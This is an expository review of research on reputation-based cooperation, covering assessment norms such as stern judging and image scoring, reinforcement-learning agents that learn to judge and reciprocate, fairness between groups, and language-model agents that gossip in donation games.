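Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 5. Agent X, which has a good reputation, meets Y, a known cheat, and refuses to help. Under stern judging, X stays good and loses no points. Z then meets X, sees its good reputation and helps. X gains 5 points, and Z stays good too. If X had helped Y, it would have lost a point and become bad.

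Under image scoring, the same refusal makes X bad. If Z helps only good agents, it now refuses X, so X has saved 1 point by refusing Y but lost the 5 points it would have gained from Z's help. Refusing X makes Z bad as well, so a single cheat has damaged the reputations of two agents that were only avoiding bad partners. X would have done better to help Y. But if agents protect their reputations by helping everyone, cheats get help too, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why image scoring is unstable in evolutionary models. Cooperation lasts only if an agent can refuse a bad partner and keep its good reputation.

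A rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation. That makes eight cases and 256 possible rules. In the 2000s Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight of these, each paired with a way of behaving, that keep cooperation high and resist invasion by other behaviour. Researchers call them the leading eight. They agree on five of the eight cases:

- An agent that helps a good partner becomes good, whatever its own reputation was (two cases).
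- An agent that refuses a good partner becomes bad, whatever its own reputation was (two cases).
- A good agent that refuses a bad partner stays good.

Each of the other three entries can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules. These include stern judging and simple standing, but not image scoring or shunning, because under both of those a good agent loses its reputation by refusing to cooperate with a bad one.

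*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this analysis to groups of three who contribute to a common pool. The study found 128 successful rules. Under all of them, agents should contribute when both companions are good, and a good agent may withhold its contribution when exactly one is bad. Groups were more fragile than pairs. Under 12 of the 128 rules, a population with too many bad agents can't recover, because bad agents have too few chances to restore their reputations.

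### When is a good reputation worth its price?

These results come from evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when Q-learners, which adapt only to their own rewards, would keep cooperating. Let γ be the discount factor, the weight that an agent gives to a reward one step in the future. An agent that refuses a good partner saves c now. In the next encounter it is bad, so its partner refuses it and it loses b. It can then restore its reputation by helping a good partner. Refusing is therefore a mistake if

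γb > c, or γ > c/b

With b = 5 and c = 1, any γ above 0.2 is enough, and most reinforcement learners use values above 0.9. Geng and colleagues proved that this condition applies to all of the leading eight if agents always see their partners' reputations and rarely explore.

The condition shows that learners who already cooperate have no reason to stop, but not that defecting learners will start to cooperate. Wei and colleagues note that universal defection is also stable under every assessment rule, because a lone helper loses c and nobody rewards it.

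### Ten learners under stern judging

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learners would find the cooperative outcome by themselves. They imposed stern judging on ten independent Q-learners. The agents met in random pairs, and each could help the other, with b = 5 and c = 1. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs, each with 10,000 episodes of 200 rounds.

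An evolutionary model of a similar population predicts 70 to 75 per cent cooperation, but the learning agents mostly defected. They cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labels everyone bad whatever they do. Even with b = 10, cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

One reason is that the labels mean nothing to the agents at first. "Good" and "bad" are the researchers' names for 1 and 0, and a learner has to discover from its rewards how others respond to each. If a large population starts at random, with a quarter of the agents using each of the four possible responses to a partner's label, then under stern judging half of the agents are good at any time. All agents get help from the quarter who help everyone. Good agents also get help from the quarter who help only the good, and bad agents from the quarter who help only the bad, so an agent gets help from half of the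 population whichever label it has.

| Response to partners | How often it gets help | How often it gives help | Average payoff (b = 5, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only good agents | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Helps only bad agents | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Helps everyone | 50% | 100% | 1.5 |
| Helps no one | 50% | 0% | 2.5 |

Agents in this population gain nothing from a good reputation, so those that never help earn the highest rewards, and learners will move towards defection.

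Once most agents defect, the labels become almost useless for recognising defectors. An agent that never helps anyone is labelled bad after meeting a good partner but good after meeting a bad one, so if everyone defects, about half of them are labelled good at any time. An agent that tries helping only partners labelled good will then waste half of its opportunities on defectors.

Such an agent, which researchers call a discriminator, does better when there are others like it. Let d be the share of discriminators in a large population, and suppose the rest always defect. Discriminators are always good under stern judging. A defector is good only if its last partner was bad, so the share g of defectors with a good reputation satisfies

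g = (1 − d)(1 − g), which gives g = (1 − d)/(2 − d)

A discriminator earns 4 points with another discriminator and loses 1 whenever it helps a defector with a good label. It therefore averages 4d − (1 − d)g, where d is the share of discriminators in the population and g is the share of defectors with a good label. A defector gains 5 points when it meets a discriminator while it has a good label, so it averages 5dg. With 10 per cent discriminators, discriminators average about −0.03 points and defectors 0.24. With 50 per cent, discriminators average 1.83 and defectors 0.83. The two averages are equal at d = c/b, where c is what the helper loses and b is what the recipient gains, which here is 0.2. Until a fifth of the population discriminates, learners' rewards therefore favour defecting. With b = 10 the threshold is only a tenth, which fits the partial success that Anastassacos and colleagues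 found at that value.

Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, in which hunting pays only if others hunt too. The reputation system, like a norm with penalties, adds a good equilibrium to the dilemma without removing the bad one, and the learners usually end up in the bad one.

### What the learners could see

A second handicap comes from the learning rule. When an agent has to consider the future, a Q-learner's update includes the value of the situation it reaches next:

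Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, β is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Anastassacos and colleagues describe learners whose situation consists only of the partner's reputation. The next partner is random, so its reputation hardly depends on what the agent has just done, and the future term is about the same whether the agent helped or refused. An agent with a good reputation does receive more help later, but it attributes that help to whatever it is doing when the help arrives.

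If the agent can also see its own reputation, refusing a good partner puts it in a different state, where its reputation is bad and it can expect less reward. The learning update can then attribute that loss to the refusal. The agents in Geng and colleagues' study and in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) see their own reputation and their partner's, and both studies had much better results.

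Chiva Gil trained populations of 500 Q-learners, which learned to cooperate under stern judging and simple standing but ended up defecting under image scoring and shunning, as the evolutionary models predict. Discriminators competed with defectors at first, and the population quickly shifted to cooperation once there were enough discriminators. Stern judging needed fewer discriminators than simple standing. In the calculation above, the two rules have the same threshold because they differ only in how they treat an agent that helps a bad partner. The advantage of stern judging may therefore come from penalising learners that still help indiscriminately.

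Chiva Gil reports that the learning algorithm also matters a great deal, and that noisier updates make cooperation more likely. Geng and colleagues similarly found that learners in a stag hunt escaped mutual defection sooner when they updated from small batches of experience, because a lucky run of encounters had more influence on their estimates. In their simulations of reputation, agents that began by defecting could reach cooperation under each of the leading eight norms. Agents also learned to cooperate under image scoring, but that test gave them no option to help a bad partner, so it excluded the temptation to do so, which is what undermines image scoring.

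The 2021 failure therefore shows that a rule with strong support in evolutionary theory can fail with a standard learner, but not that reinforcement learning fails in general. Details as small as whether agents see their own reputations may determine whether they learn to cooperate.

### Fixed reciprocators and a reward for introspection

Anastassacos and colleagues proposed two ways to get their learners to cooperate, and tested both with b = 5. The first was to add fixed-strategy agents that always help good partners and refuse bad ones. When these agents made up 20 per cent of the population, the learners suddenly and reliably began to cooperate, and the same share was enough in populations of other sizes. This share equals the threshold c/b from the calculation above, because the fixed agents supply the discriminators that the learners could not produce on their own.

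This is a much larger share than fixed-strategy agents need to decide which of two conventions emerges, because here they have to offset the advantage of defecting. The learners ended up behaving the same way as the fixed agents. They did not learn to help everyone, because stern judging gives a bad reputation to those who help agents with a bad reputation.

The second remedy was an intrinsic reward that Anastassacos and colleagues call introspection. Each agent receives a mixture of its actual payoff U and the payoff S that it would get by playing against a copy of itself:

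R = αU + (1 − α)S

An agent gets 4 for cooperating with a copy of itself and 0 for defecting, so the added term favours cooperation. The paper leaves it unclear how much introspection works best. In its formula, α = 1 means no introspection, but its text treats α = 1 as the maximum. It also gives the best α as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another.

With introspection alone, cooperation rose to at most 75 per cent, although the agents used strategies that depend on reputation almost 90 per cent of the time. Cooperation was limited because some agents helped good agents and refused bad ones, while others followed the reverse code. The reverse code also works if everyone uses it. Under stern judging, an agent that helps the bad and refuses the good is always judged bad, so in a population of such agents, all have bad reputations and help one another. But agents with different codes refuse to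 help each other.

Introspection can't settle which code to use, because an agent playing against a copy of itself always agrees with its partner. A split also gives agents a reason to defect. If half of a large population uses each code, everyone cooperates in half of their meetings and averages 2 points. A lone defector averages 2.5, because its label depends on which kind of partner it last refused, so the users of each code help it half of the time.

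Agents with a fixed strategy of reciprocating give the labels the shared meaning they otherwise lack. When Anastassacos and colleagues combined the two remedies, cooperation reached at least 90 per cent with only 5 per cent of the population fixed.

### When the agents must also do the judging

So far, an outside authority has assigned every reputation, with only rare errors. Anastassacos and colleagues then removed that authority. After each encounter, a randomly chosen third agent judged both players, and each agent had to learn its own rules for judging others and for responding to their reputations.

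Agents get no direct reward for judging others. A careful judge makes reputations slightly more informative for everybody, but it gains almost nothing from any single judgement, so it can learn little from its rewards about whether it judged well. If the agents first learn to defect, they ignore reputations, and the quality of a judgement then affects nobody's payoff. Without help, the agents did not learn to cooperate.

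| Help given to the learners | Fixed authority with stern judging | Agents judge one another |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly defection | Mostly defection |
| Fixed reciprocators only | Reliable cooperation with 20% fixed agents | 30% cooperation with 50% fixed agents |
| Fixed reciprocators and introspection | At least 90% cooperation with 5% fixed agents | 80% cooperation with 50% fixed agents |

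In the most successful of these decentralised runs, the agents settled on image scoring rather than stern judging about 75 per cent of the time. Image scoring is easier to agree on because a judge needs to know only what the agent did, while stern judging requires judges to agree first on the recipient's reputation. Image scoring may also have been safer here than in evolutionary models. Half the population could never start helping bad agents, so cheats had less to gain even if some learners became too generous.

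An intermediate arrangement lets a central learner choose the rule. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) describes early results with such a learner. The learner watches a sample of encounters, selects an assessment rule for the whole population, and receives a reward equal to the resulting rate of cooperation. The other agents adapt by copying successful strategies. The central learner could sustain high cooperation, but it did better when it saw more encounters, because the best rule depends on the population's strategies, which it cannot observe directly. It sees only actions, and a refusal could come from either a defector or a discriminator.

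### Can cooperation be fair between groups?

People who use real reputation systems often also notice one another's group. Smit and Santos give the example of Airbnb, where guests have ratings and profile pictures, and hosts have been less willing to accept guests with distinctively African American names. They studied a population with a 90 per cent majority and a 10 per cent minority. The two groups have identical abilities and payoffs, but both an agent's choice and the assessment rule can depend on whether the agent and its partner belong to the same group. For instance, a population might use stern judging for encounters within a group and image scoring for encounters between groups.

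A combined rule has one four-entry rule for each kind of encounter, so there are 256 combined rules. Each of the two groups can follow any of 16 strategies, which makes 65,536 combinations of rules and strategies. Smit and Santos checked the evolutionary stability of every combination. They measured fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's.

If the majority always defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can cooperate while the minority defects. A rough calculation with b = 5 and c = 1 suggests why. An agent's action as a donor sets its reputation until it is next a donor, and it is a recipient once on average in between. If only its own group helps, a good reputation is worth about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points to a minority member, less than the 1 point it gives up by helping. For a majority member, a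 good reputation is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points.

Rules that ignore groups led to fair outcomes, though not always to cooperative ones, since the outcome is also fair when both groups defect. Some biased rules, which treat groups differently, led to a stable but unfair state in which members of the majority help only one another and the minority always defects. But under some biased rules, strategies that ignored groups were stable, and cooperation was both high and fair. Discrimination by one group is not stable if everyone in the other group ignores group membership.

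Smit and Santos then replaced the evolutionary model with 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, and ran each simulation for 250,000 interactions. With b = 10, stern judging and close variants of it came near the levels of cooperation and fairness that the stability analysis had predicted. Other rules that had done equally well in that analysis produced less cooperation, less fairness or both.

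This result for stern judging is far better than the 40 per cent that Anastassacos and colleagues obtained with the same benefit-to-cost ratio. The learning rule probably accounts for part of the difference. Smit and Santos's agents don't see their own reputations either, but when an agent receives help, it credits the help to its own most recent action as a donor. This builds in a link between past conduct and present treatment, which the earlier learners lacked. When the benefit was smaller, Smit and Santos's agents were less likely to reach cooperation, and their success still depended heavily on how many of them started out as discriminators.

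In a shorter paper, *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), the same researchers studied a rule that applies stern judging within groups and image scoring between them. Under this rule, some populations learned to cooperate fairly, while others often ended up with cooperation that benefited only the majority. Designers therefore can't rely on a rule just because it has a fair equilibrium, since learners may settle on another one.

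### Tracing a reward back through other agents' judgements

Crediting the help an agent receives to its last donation is a crude shortcut, because its reputation may reflect many earlier actions and its behaviour also affects agents it never meets. Suppose X helps Y and Y gives X a good rating. Z sees the rating and helps X, which affects Z's reputation and how others treat Z. Any of these agents may later meet X. Working out how one action influences an agent's later rewards through all these paths is what Lin and colleagues call the influence attribution problem.

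This is a form of the credit assignment problem that the berry-eating agents faced. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't model what happens between an action and a later reward, so an agent can easily fail to connect helping with its delayed benefit when everybody else's behaviour also affects the reward.

Lin and colleagues' method, the reciprocity gradient, calculates step by step how an agent's giving affects its own reward. In their game, a donor gives any amount between 0 and 1, and the recipient then rates the donor on the same scale. Suppose each unit given takes c = 1 point from the donor and adds b = 10 points to the recipient, and an agent's reputation is the average of its last five ratings. If the agent gives 0.1 more, it loses 0.1 points. If its rating also rises by 0.1, its reputation rises by 0.02. If the next donor gives an amount equal to the agent's reputation, the agent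 receives 0.02 more, which is worth 0.2 points. That is already twice what it lost, and the rating will count towards its average for four more rounds.

Multiplying the effects along such a path is the chain rule of calculus. The standard software for training neural networks can apply it to all the paths at once, as long as it has a formula for every step. The agent doesn't know how others decide how much to give and how to rate others, so it trains neural networks to predict both from what it has observed. It then replays past sequences of meetings with these models in place of the real agents, calculates how its reward would change if it behaved slightly differently, and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It learns how much to give and how to rate others, and its only reward is the payoff from the game.

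In the hardest test, the learner met two other agents, one of which never gave anything. The other gave more when its own reputation and its partner's were high, so the learner had to build up its own reputation and rate this agent well. The learner reached 99 per cent of the payoff available under full cooperation. It did equally well when it was given the other agents' actual decision rules, so the flaws in its models of them hardly mattered.

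Four other learning methods failed whenever the best behaviour depended on reputations, and all four learned to act the same way whatever the partner's reputation. One of them, LR2, adds a bonus for a good reputation to the reward. In the hardest test, both LR2 and TD3, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, learned to give almost nothing to anybody.

The 99 per cent depended partly on meeting the same partners again. When each agent met every other only once in each role, so that reputation was the only link between encounters, the learner's payoff fell to 79 per cent of the reference. The learner still gave different amounts to agents with different reputations, but it began to give everyone the same rating. An agent has much less to gain from rating others accurately when it is unlikely to meet them again.

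Lin and colleagues' single learner also had the advantage of an established population, in which the other agents followed fixed rules throughout and at least some already rewarded a good reputation. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners had no such partners until the researchers added fixed reciprocators. If every agent used the reciprocity gradient at once, each would be modelling others whose behaviour was also changing. Lin and colleagues did not test whether cooperation could develop under those conditions.

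## Can agents work out their own rules for judging one another?

Agents that receive a fixed assessment rule only have to learn how to respond to ratings. Agents without one must also learn how to give them, and neither skill is worth much without the other. Suppose agents rate one another 1 or 0. A share u of them give a 1 for helping and a 0 for refusing, while the rest do the reverse. A share v help partners rated 1, while the rest help partners rated 0. If one rating decides how the next partner responds, helping raises an agent's own chance of receiving help by

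(2u − 1)(2v − 1)

When u and v are both 0.6, this comes to 0.04. In a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, the agent gives up 1 point to gain 0.2 on average. If the two shares are equal, helping brings a net gain only when both are above about 0.72 or below about 0.28. In the second case, most agents use the reverse code.

Judges also get no direct reward for rating accurately. Anastassacos and colleagues' learners faced the same problem when they had to judge one another.

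### A built-in concern for reputation

An early study avoided both problems by defining good conduct in advance. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people with reinforcement learners in Clean Up, a game where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear pollution from a river. Players in groups of five earned a point per apple and could fine one another. An agent's reputation was the amount of pollution it had recently cleared.

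The researchers gave the learners a concern for this reputation by adding an intrinsic reward:

−2.7 × shortfall behind the group's average − 0.18 × excess above it

The two weights are averages, since they varied slightly between agents. An agent that contributes one unit less than the average loses as much reward as it would gain from almost three apples, while an agent that contributes one unit more loses very little.

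McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each of two conditions and recruited 120 people, who played in both. In the identifiable condition, each person had a different colour and could see how much everyone in the group had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and people could see only how much they had cleaned themselves. Agents in the anonymous condition could not track cleaning by other agents more than nine squares away.

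People and learners both cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. They also took turns at the river more often and were less likely to keep to separate stretches of it, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The payoffs may explain why taking turns helped. When all five people in a group cleaned a lot, they collected 372 apples each on average, compared with 110 when none did. A lone free-rider collected 466 and a lone cleaner 150. These four payoffs rank in the same order as those in the game of chicken, where each player would rather the other gave way.

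The match between people and learners suggests that a concern for reputation can help a group decide who works when, as well as how much. But the designers decided that cleaning was what mattered, and the environment measured how much everyone did, so the learners never had to work out what deserved credit.

### Rewards scaled by reputation

Agents trained with LR2 (Learning with Reputation Reward) produce the ratings themselves. Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 of them on a square grid. Each agent chooses to cooperate or defect and plays that action against its four neighbours. Two cooperators each get 1, and two defectors each get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets T, which is above 1, and the cooperator gets S, which is below 0.

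After each round, agents rate their neighbours. An agent's reputation is a running average of its ratings, between 0 and 1. The reward it learns from is

[β + (1 − β) × reputation] × total payoff from the four games

With β = 0.5, an agent with a reputation of 1 keeps its whole payoff and an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half.

A second neural network in each agent learns how to rate. Its reward compares what the agent earns from one neighbour with its average across all neighbours. If S = −0.33, for example, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour averages 0.67 per game, so it earns 1 point less than average from the defector. (As printed, the formula adds up these differences over all four neighbours, which always gives zero, so the method presumably treats each neighbour separately.) The training then estimates how a rating changes the neighbour's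 later behaviour. A low rating makes defection less rewarding for the neighbour. If the neighbour learns to cooperate as a result, the agent that rated it earns more, which gives that agent a reason to judge well. An agent also loses reward if its ratings differ from those that others give the same neighbour.

The agents learned to give defectors ratings below 0.1, while cooperators averaged about 0.75 even in one of the harder games. Ren and colleagues measured 98 per cent cooperation with T = 1.3 and S = −0.3. When agents could see reputations but their rewards did not depend on those reputations, cooperation was zero.

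The value of β can determine whether an agent earns more by cooperating or defecting. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, with T = 1.30 and S = −0.33, an agent with two cooperating neighbours earns 1.34 by cooperating. By defecting it earns 2.60 before scaling, which becomes 1.30 if β is 0.5 and 1.56 if β is 0.6. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only at the lower value.

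| β | Cooperating neighbours needed before cooperation pays | Cooperation in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 98% |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 4 of 4 | 15% |

The learned ratings produced only slightly more cooperation than a simple rule. As T rose from 1.30 to 1.37, cooperation under LR2 fell from 82 to 15 per cent. When Ren and colleagues assigned reputations by image scoring instead, cooperation fell from 80 to 11 per cent. Stern judging produced no cooperation. The agents seem to have learned a rule close to image scoring, and most of the benefit probably came from the scaled reward.

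That reward has to apply to nearly everyone. When a tenth of the agents learned from the game's payoffs alone, cooperation at T = 1.30 dropped from 82 to 35 per cent. Lin and colleagues make the more basic criticism that LR2 assumes what it was meant to show, because its designers wrote the usefulness of a good reputation into the reward and the agents never have to discover it.

### Does a good reputation make exploitation worse?

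Another objection, from Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is that scaling a reward also scales a loss. Suppose an agent helps a partner that gives nothing back, for a loss of 0.1 before scaling. With β = 0.5, the loss stays at 0.1 if the agent's reputation is 1 but falls to 0.05 if its reputation is 0. An agent with a good reputation therefore loses more when a defector exploits it, which could discourage cooperation early in training, when defectors are common.

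The arithmetic is right, but LR2's original design makes the problem less serious. LR2 scales an agent's total reward from four games. With S = −0.33, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones still earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so a good reputation increases a cooperator's loss only when all four neighbours defect. Song and colleagues tested LR2 on agents that met one random partner at a time, which made losses much more frequent. They also let reputation run from −1 to 1. With that range and β = 0.5, an agent with the worst reputation has its rewards multiplied by zero, so it loses nothing by helping and gains nothing from being helped.

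The objection is stronger when c, the helper's loss, is larger. An agent that always helps, and receives help in a share h of its meetings, earns hb − c on average. A good reputation increases its reward only if this is positive, so h must exceed c/b. With b = 0.5, more than a fifth of partners must help if c = 0.1, and more than three fifths if c = 0.3. This fits Song and colleagues' observation that LR2 struggled in harsher games, which led them to compare the methods at c = 0.1.

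It is also not always clear which version of LR2 people are discussing. Lin and colleagues found that the released code, by default, adds four times the agent's reputation to its payoff instead of scaling the payoff. The objection does not apply to that version, because the exploited helper would get 3.9 with a reputation of 1 and −0.1 with a reputation of 0. But the published results on the grid are identical to those for β = 0.6, so they probably come from the version that scales the payoff.

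### Learning to judge from the game's payoffs

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, uses no reward for reputation. Each agent holds an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and shares these opinions with its neighbours on a social network. It has three neural networks, which act in the following order:

1. The gossip module combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours.
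2. The policy chooses an action, given the agent's opinion of its partner and its own reputation among its neighbours.
3. The interaction module revises the opinion of the partner, using what both of them did in their last two meetings.

In training, the interaction module runs before the policy. The policy's choice then depends on an opinion that the interaction and gossip modules both helped to produce, so the reward can correct all three. The correction passes from the policy to the interaction module and then to the gossip module. A judge gets no direct reward for its opinions, but it can learn from the reward for acting on them, at least for opinions that it will use itself. However, the opinions used in training already reflect the meeting's outcome, including the agent's own move, which the policy could not have known when it chose.

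Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine defected on any partner with a reputation below 0.5. The COOPER agent cooperated until its reputation passed that threshold and partners began to cooperate with it. It then formed a good opinion of those partners, which spread through the network, so they began to cooperate with one another too. The loss function in these tests rewarded agreement with neighbours' opinions.

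They dropped that term when all ten agents were learning from scratch. The agents played a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, in episodes of 50 steps, on three kinds of network. Cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, lower on small-world networks and lowest when every agent was connected to every other. COOPER did better than LR2 and an ordinary learner on all three. The results on scale-free networks depended heavily on the size of the group and on how agents rated one another at the start.

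| Agents | Opinions at the start | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All 0 | 73% |
| 10 | All −1 | 56% |
| 10 | Random | 48% |
| 10 | All +1 | 38% |
| 30 | All 0 | 40% |
| 60 | All 0 | 34% |

Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network, which leaves agents with poorer information about one another. But they trained the larger groups for the same number of steps as the smaller ones, so the larger groups may simply have needed more training.

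Removing the gossip module reduced cooperation considerably, and without the interaction module, cooperation did not emerge. This makes sense because agents that only average one another's opinions cannot find out who helped, and if every opinion starts at 0, they have nothing to pass on.

### A rule that rewards defection

In the fully connected groups, all ten agents learned much the same strange rule. They tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and cooperate with those they had previously defected against. The leading eight rules, by contrast, generally lead agents to cooperate with partners that have just cooperated.

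Song and colleagues describe a simplified version for two agents, A and B. Each cooperates if its opinion of the other is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. An agent lowers its opinion of the other by 1 after cooperating and raises it by 1 after defecting. Its opinion therefore depends only on its own actions, not its partner's.

Both opinions start at 0, so both agents cooperate and both opinions fall to −1. Both agents then defect, the opinions return to 0 and the cycle repeats. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent can gain by always defecting. Song and colleagues call it one because B gains nothing by defecting once when it should have cooperated.

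| B's behaviour | B's payoff in the first meeting | B's payoff in the second | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Defects once, then follows the rule | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

If B always defects, A still cooperates in every other meeting, and B earns two and a half times as much as it would by following the rule. Even a single defection brings a very small net gain, because the agents discount rewards by 1 per cent per step and the 0.3 loss comes later. The rule is also wasteful when both agents follow it, since constant cooperation would earn each of them 0.2 per meeting.

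The trained agents' behaviour is more complicated than this simplified rule. For example, they cooperate more readily when their own reputation is high, and gossip also changes their opinions. A constant defector might therefore do less well against them than against the rule.

### Is agreement in judgement enough for a norm?

Song and colleagues say that a reputation norm has emerged once the agents' separately learned ways of judging converge. Convergence makes the norm a shared assessment rule, but a social norm also needs approval and disapproval that leave an agent worse off for breaking it. In the simplified version of the fully connected group's rule, an agent's opinion does not depend on its partner's behaviour, so a defector risks no disapproval. The rule is not a convention either, because an agent would do better to abandon it while its partner kept to it.

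Agents may not need to agree on how to judge one another in order to cooperate. On scale-free networks, well-connected agents learned a rule much like the one in fully connected groups. Agents with few neighbours learned to cooperate except after mutual cooperation, when they sometimes defected. Groups on scale-free networks disagreed more about how to judge than fully connected groups did, but they cooperated more. The networks differ in other ways too, so disagreement may not be why cooperation was higher.

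Ren and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They varied the penalty for disagreeing with other judges, and cooperation was highest when this penalty had a fifth of the weight of the game-based reward. In the hardest game, cooperation was lowest when the two had equal weight. An agent trained mainly to agree can do so by copying a mistaken rating. If all agents give everyone the same rating, they agree perfectly, but their ratings can't distinguish helpers from defectors.

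A better test would measure agreement and also add an agent that always defects to a trained group. Researchers could see whether its reputation fell, whether the others stopped helping it, and whether it then earned less than the rest.

### How far should opinions travel?

COOPER agents always gossip with the same neighbours. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) let the network change as agents moved or met new partners. They fixed the rules for judging and varied only the reach of gossip. Agents average their opinions with everyone within a given radius. If one of three agents rates a fourth −1 and the other two rate it 0, all three end up at −0.33. An agent's reputation is the average opinion of it over recent steps, and its reward is its payoff plus that reputation.

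In the first test, 15 agents played a prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. They approved of cooperators and disapproved of anyone who defected on them when they had cooperated. About 95 per cent of choices were cooperative, however far gossip reached, while agents without reputations always defected. The added reward explains most of this result. Among cooperators, an agent gets 2 points for cooperating and 3 for defecting, but once its reputation has settled near 1 or −1, the added reward changes these totals to 3 and 2, so gossip makes little difference.

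The second test was Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples that grow back more slowly as they become scarce and stop growing where none are left. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for a while. The agents disapproved of any agent that took one of the last two apples in view or fired at an agent in good standing. They also disapproved of every agent they saw in a place with no apples, whether or not it had eaten the apples there.

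All the groups with reputations collected more than 110 apples per agent, compared with about 50 in groups without them. Wider gossip led to larger and more sustainable harvests, but sharing opinions with everyone also made earnings less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that an agent with a bad reputation became a target for the whole population and had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the gain in sustainability without making earnings less equal.

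In the condition without gossip, agents knew only their own opinions of others, but the reputation used in an agent's reward was still an average over the whole population. The experiment therefore mainly tests how gossip helps agents recognise others. Consistent with this, agents that shared opinions with everyone were the most likely to aim their beams at those with bad reputations.

### Judging in words

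Language-model agents can explain a judgement as well as give a score. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had them play donation games in which no pair met twice. After each donation or refusal, the recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from positive to negative. The researchers prompted the agents to maximise their own long-term payoff.

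If the game has no fixed end and future rewards matter enough, cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria when agents can gossip, but defection is the only equilibrium when they can't. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in games with no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
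| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three averages varied widely across five runs, as one would expect if some groups settled on cooperation and others on defection. The games were also short, with only four decisions per donor, so they show how quickly agents can start cooperating but provide little evidence of how long cooperation lasts.

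The models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models mostly defected when the game had a known end, even with gossip, whereas some chat models kept cooperating. The reasoning models were also more likely to criticise defectors, while the chat models usually commented on them neutrally. The reasoning models' cooperation therefore seems to depend more on whether a good reputation will benefit them later.

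Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 that had no agreed meaning, and cooperation dropped sharply. Telling the agents that 1 was positive helped, but several models still cooperated less than they had with written messages. Words such as "selfish" and "generous" already mean much the same to every copy of a language model, so the agents start with most of the agreement that other learners have to build. Lin and colleagues note that such experiments show what gossip adds for agents that can already reason about social situations. Their own learner starts with random weights, and the ratings initially mean nothing to it. They suggest adding a similar learner to a population of language-model agents for comparison.

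## When does it pay to trust a partner?

Ratings and gossip don't help an agent whose partners have no record, so it has to rely on its own dealings with them. Suppose that cooperating with a trustworthy partner pays 4, cooperating with an untrustworthy one pays −1, and abstaining pays 0. If the agent puts the chance that a partner is trustworthy at p, cooperating has an expected payoff of

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1

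The agent should therefore trust the partner when p is above 0.2. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain. If the agent could lose 4 and gain only 1, the threshold would be 0.8, so the same partner can be worth trusting in one game and not in another.

### The trap of distrust

The agent has to learn p from experience. A simple estimate is the number of good outcomes plus 1, divided by the number of meetings plus 2. The estimate starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 after three betrayals in a row. After a fourth, it falls to 0.17 and the agent stops cooperating. The agent then has no more dealings with the partner, so the estimate never changes again.

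A partner that cooperates half of the time is worth an average of 1.5 points per meeting, but there is a 1 in 16 chance that it will fail to cooperate in all of its first four meetings with the agent. An agent that trusts too little never discovers its mistake, unlike one that trusts too much, which loses points and learns from the losses. The same problem affects partners that have reformed, since no agent gives them a chance to show it.

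One solution is to explore occasionally. *Towards Machines that Trust* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2023) uses Thompson sampling, which explores more when there is little evidence. The agent draws a random value from the range that its evidence leaves plausible, and acts on that value rather than on its average estimate. In the example above, an agent that has been betrayed four times and has had no good outcomes would still draw a value above 0.2 about a third of the time. After twenty betrayals, it would do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

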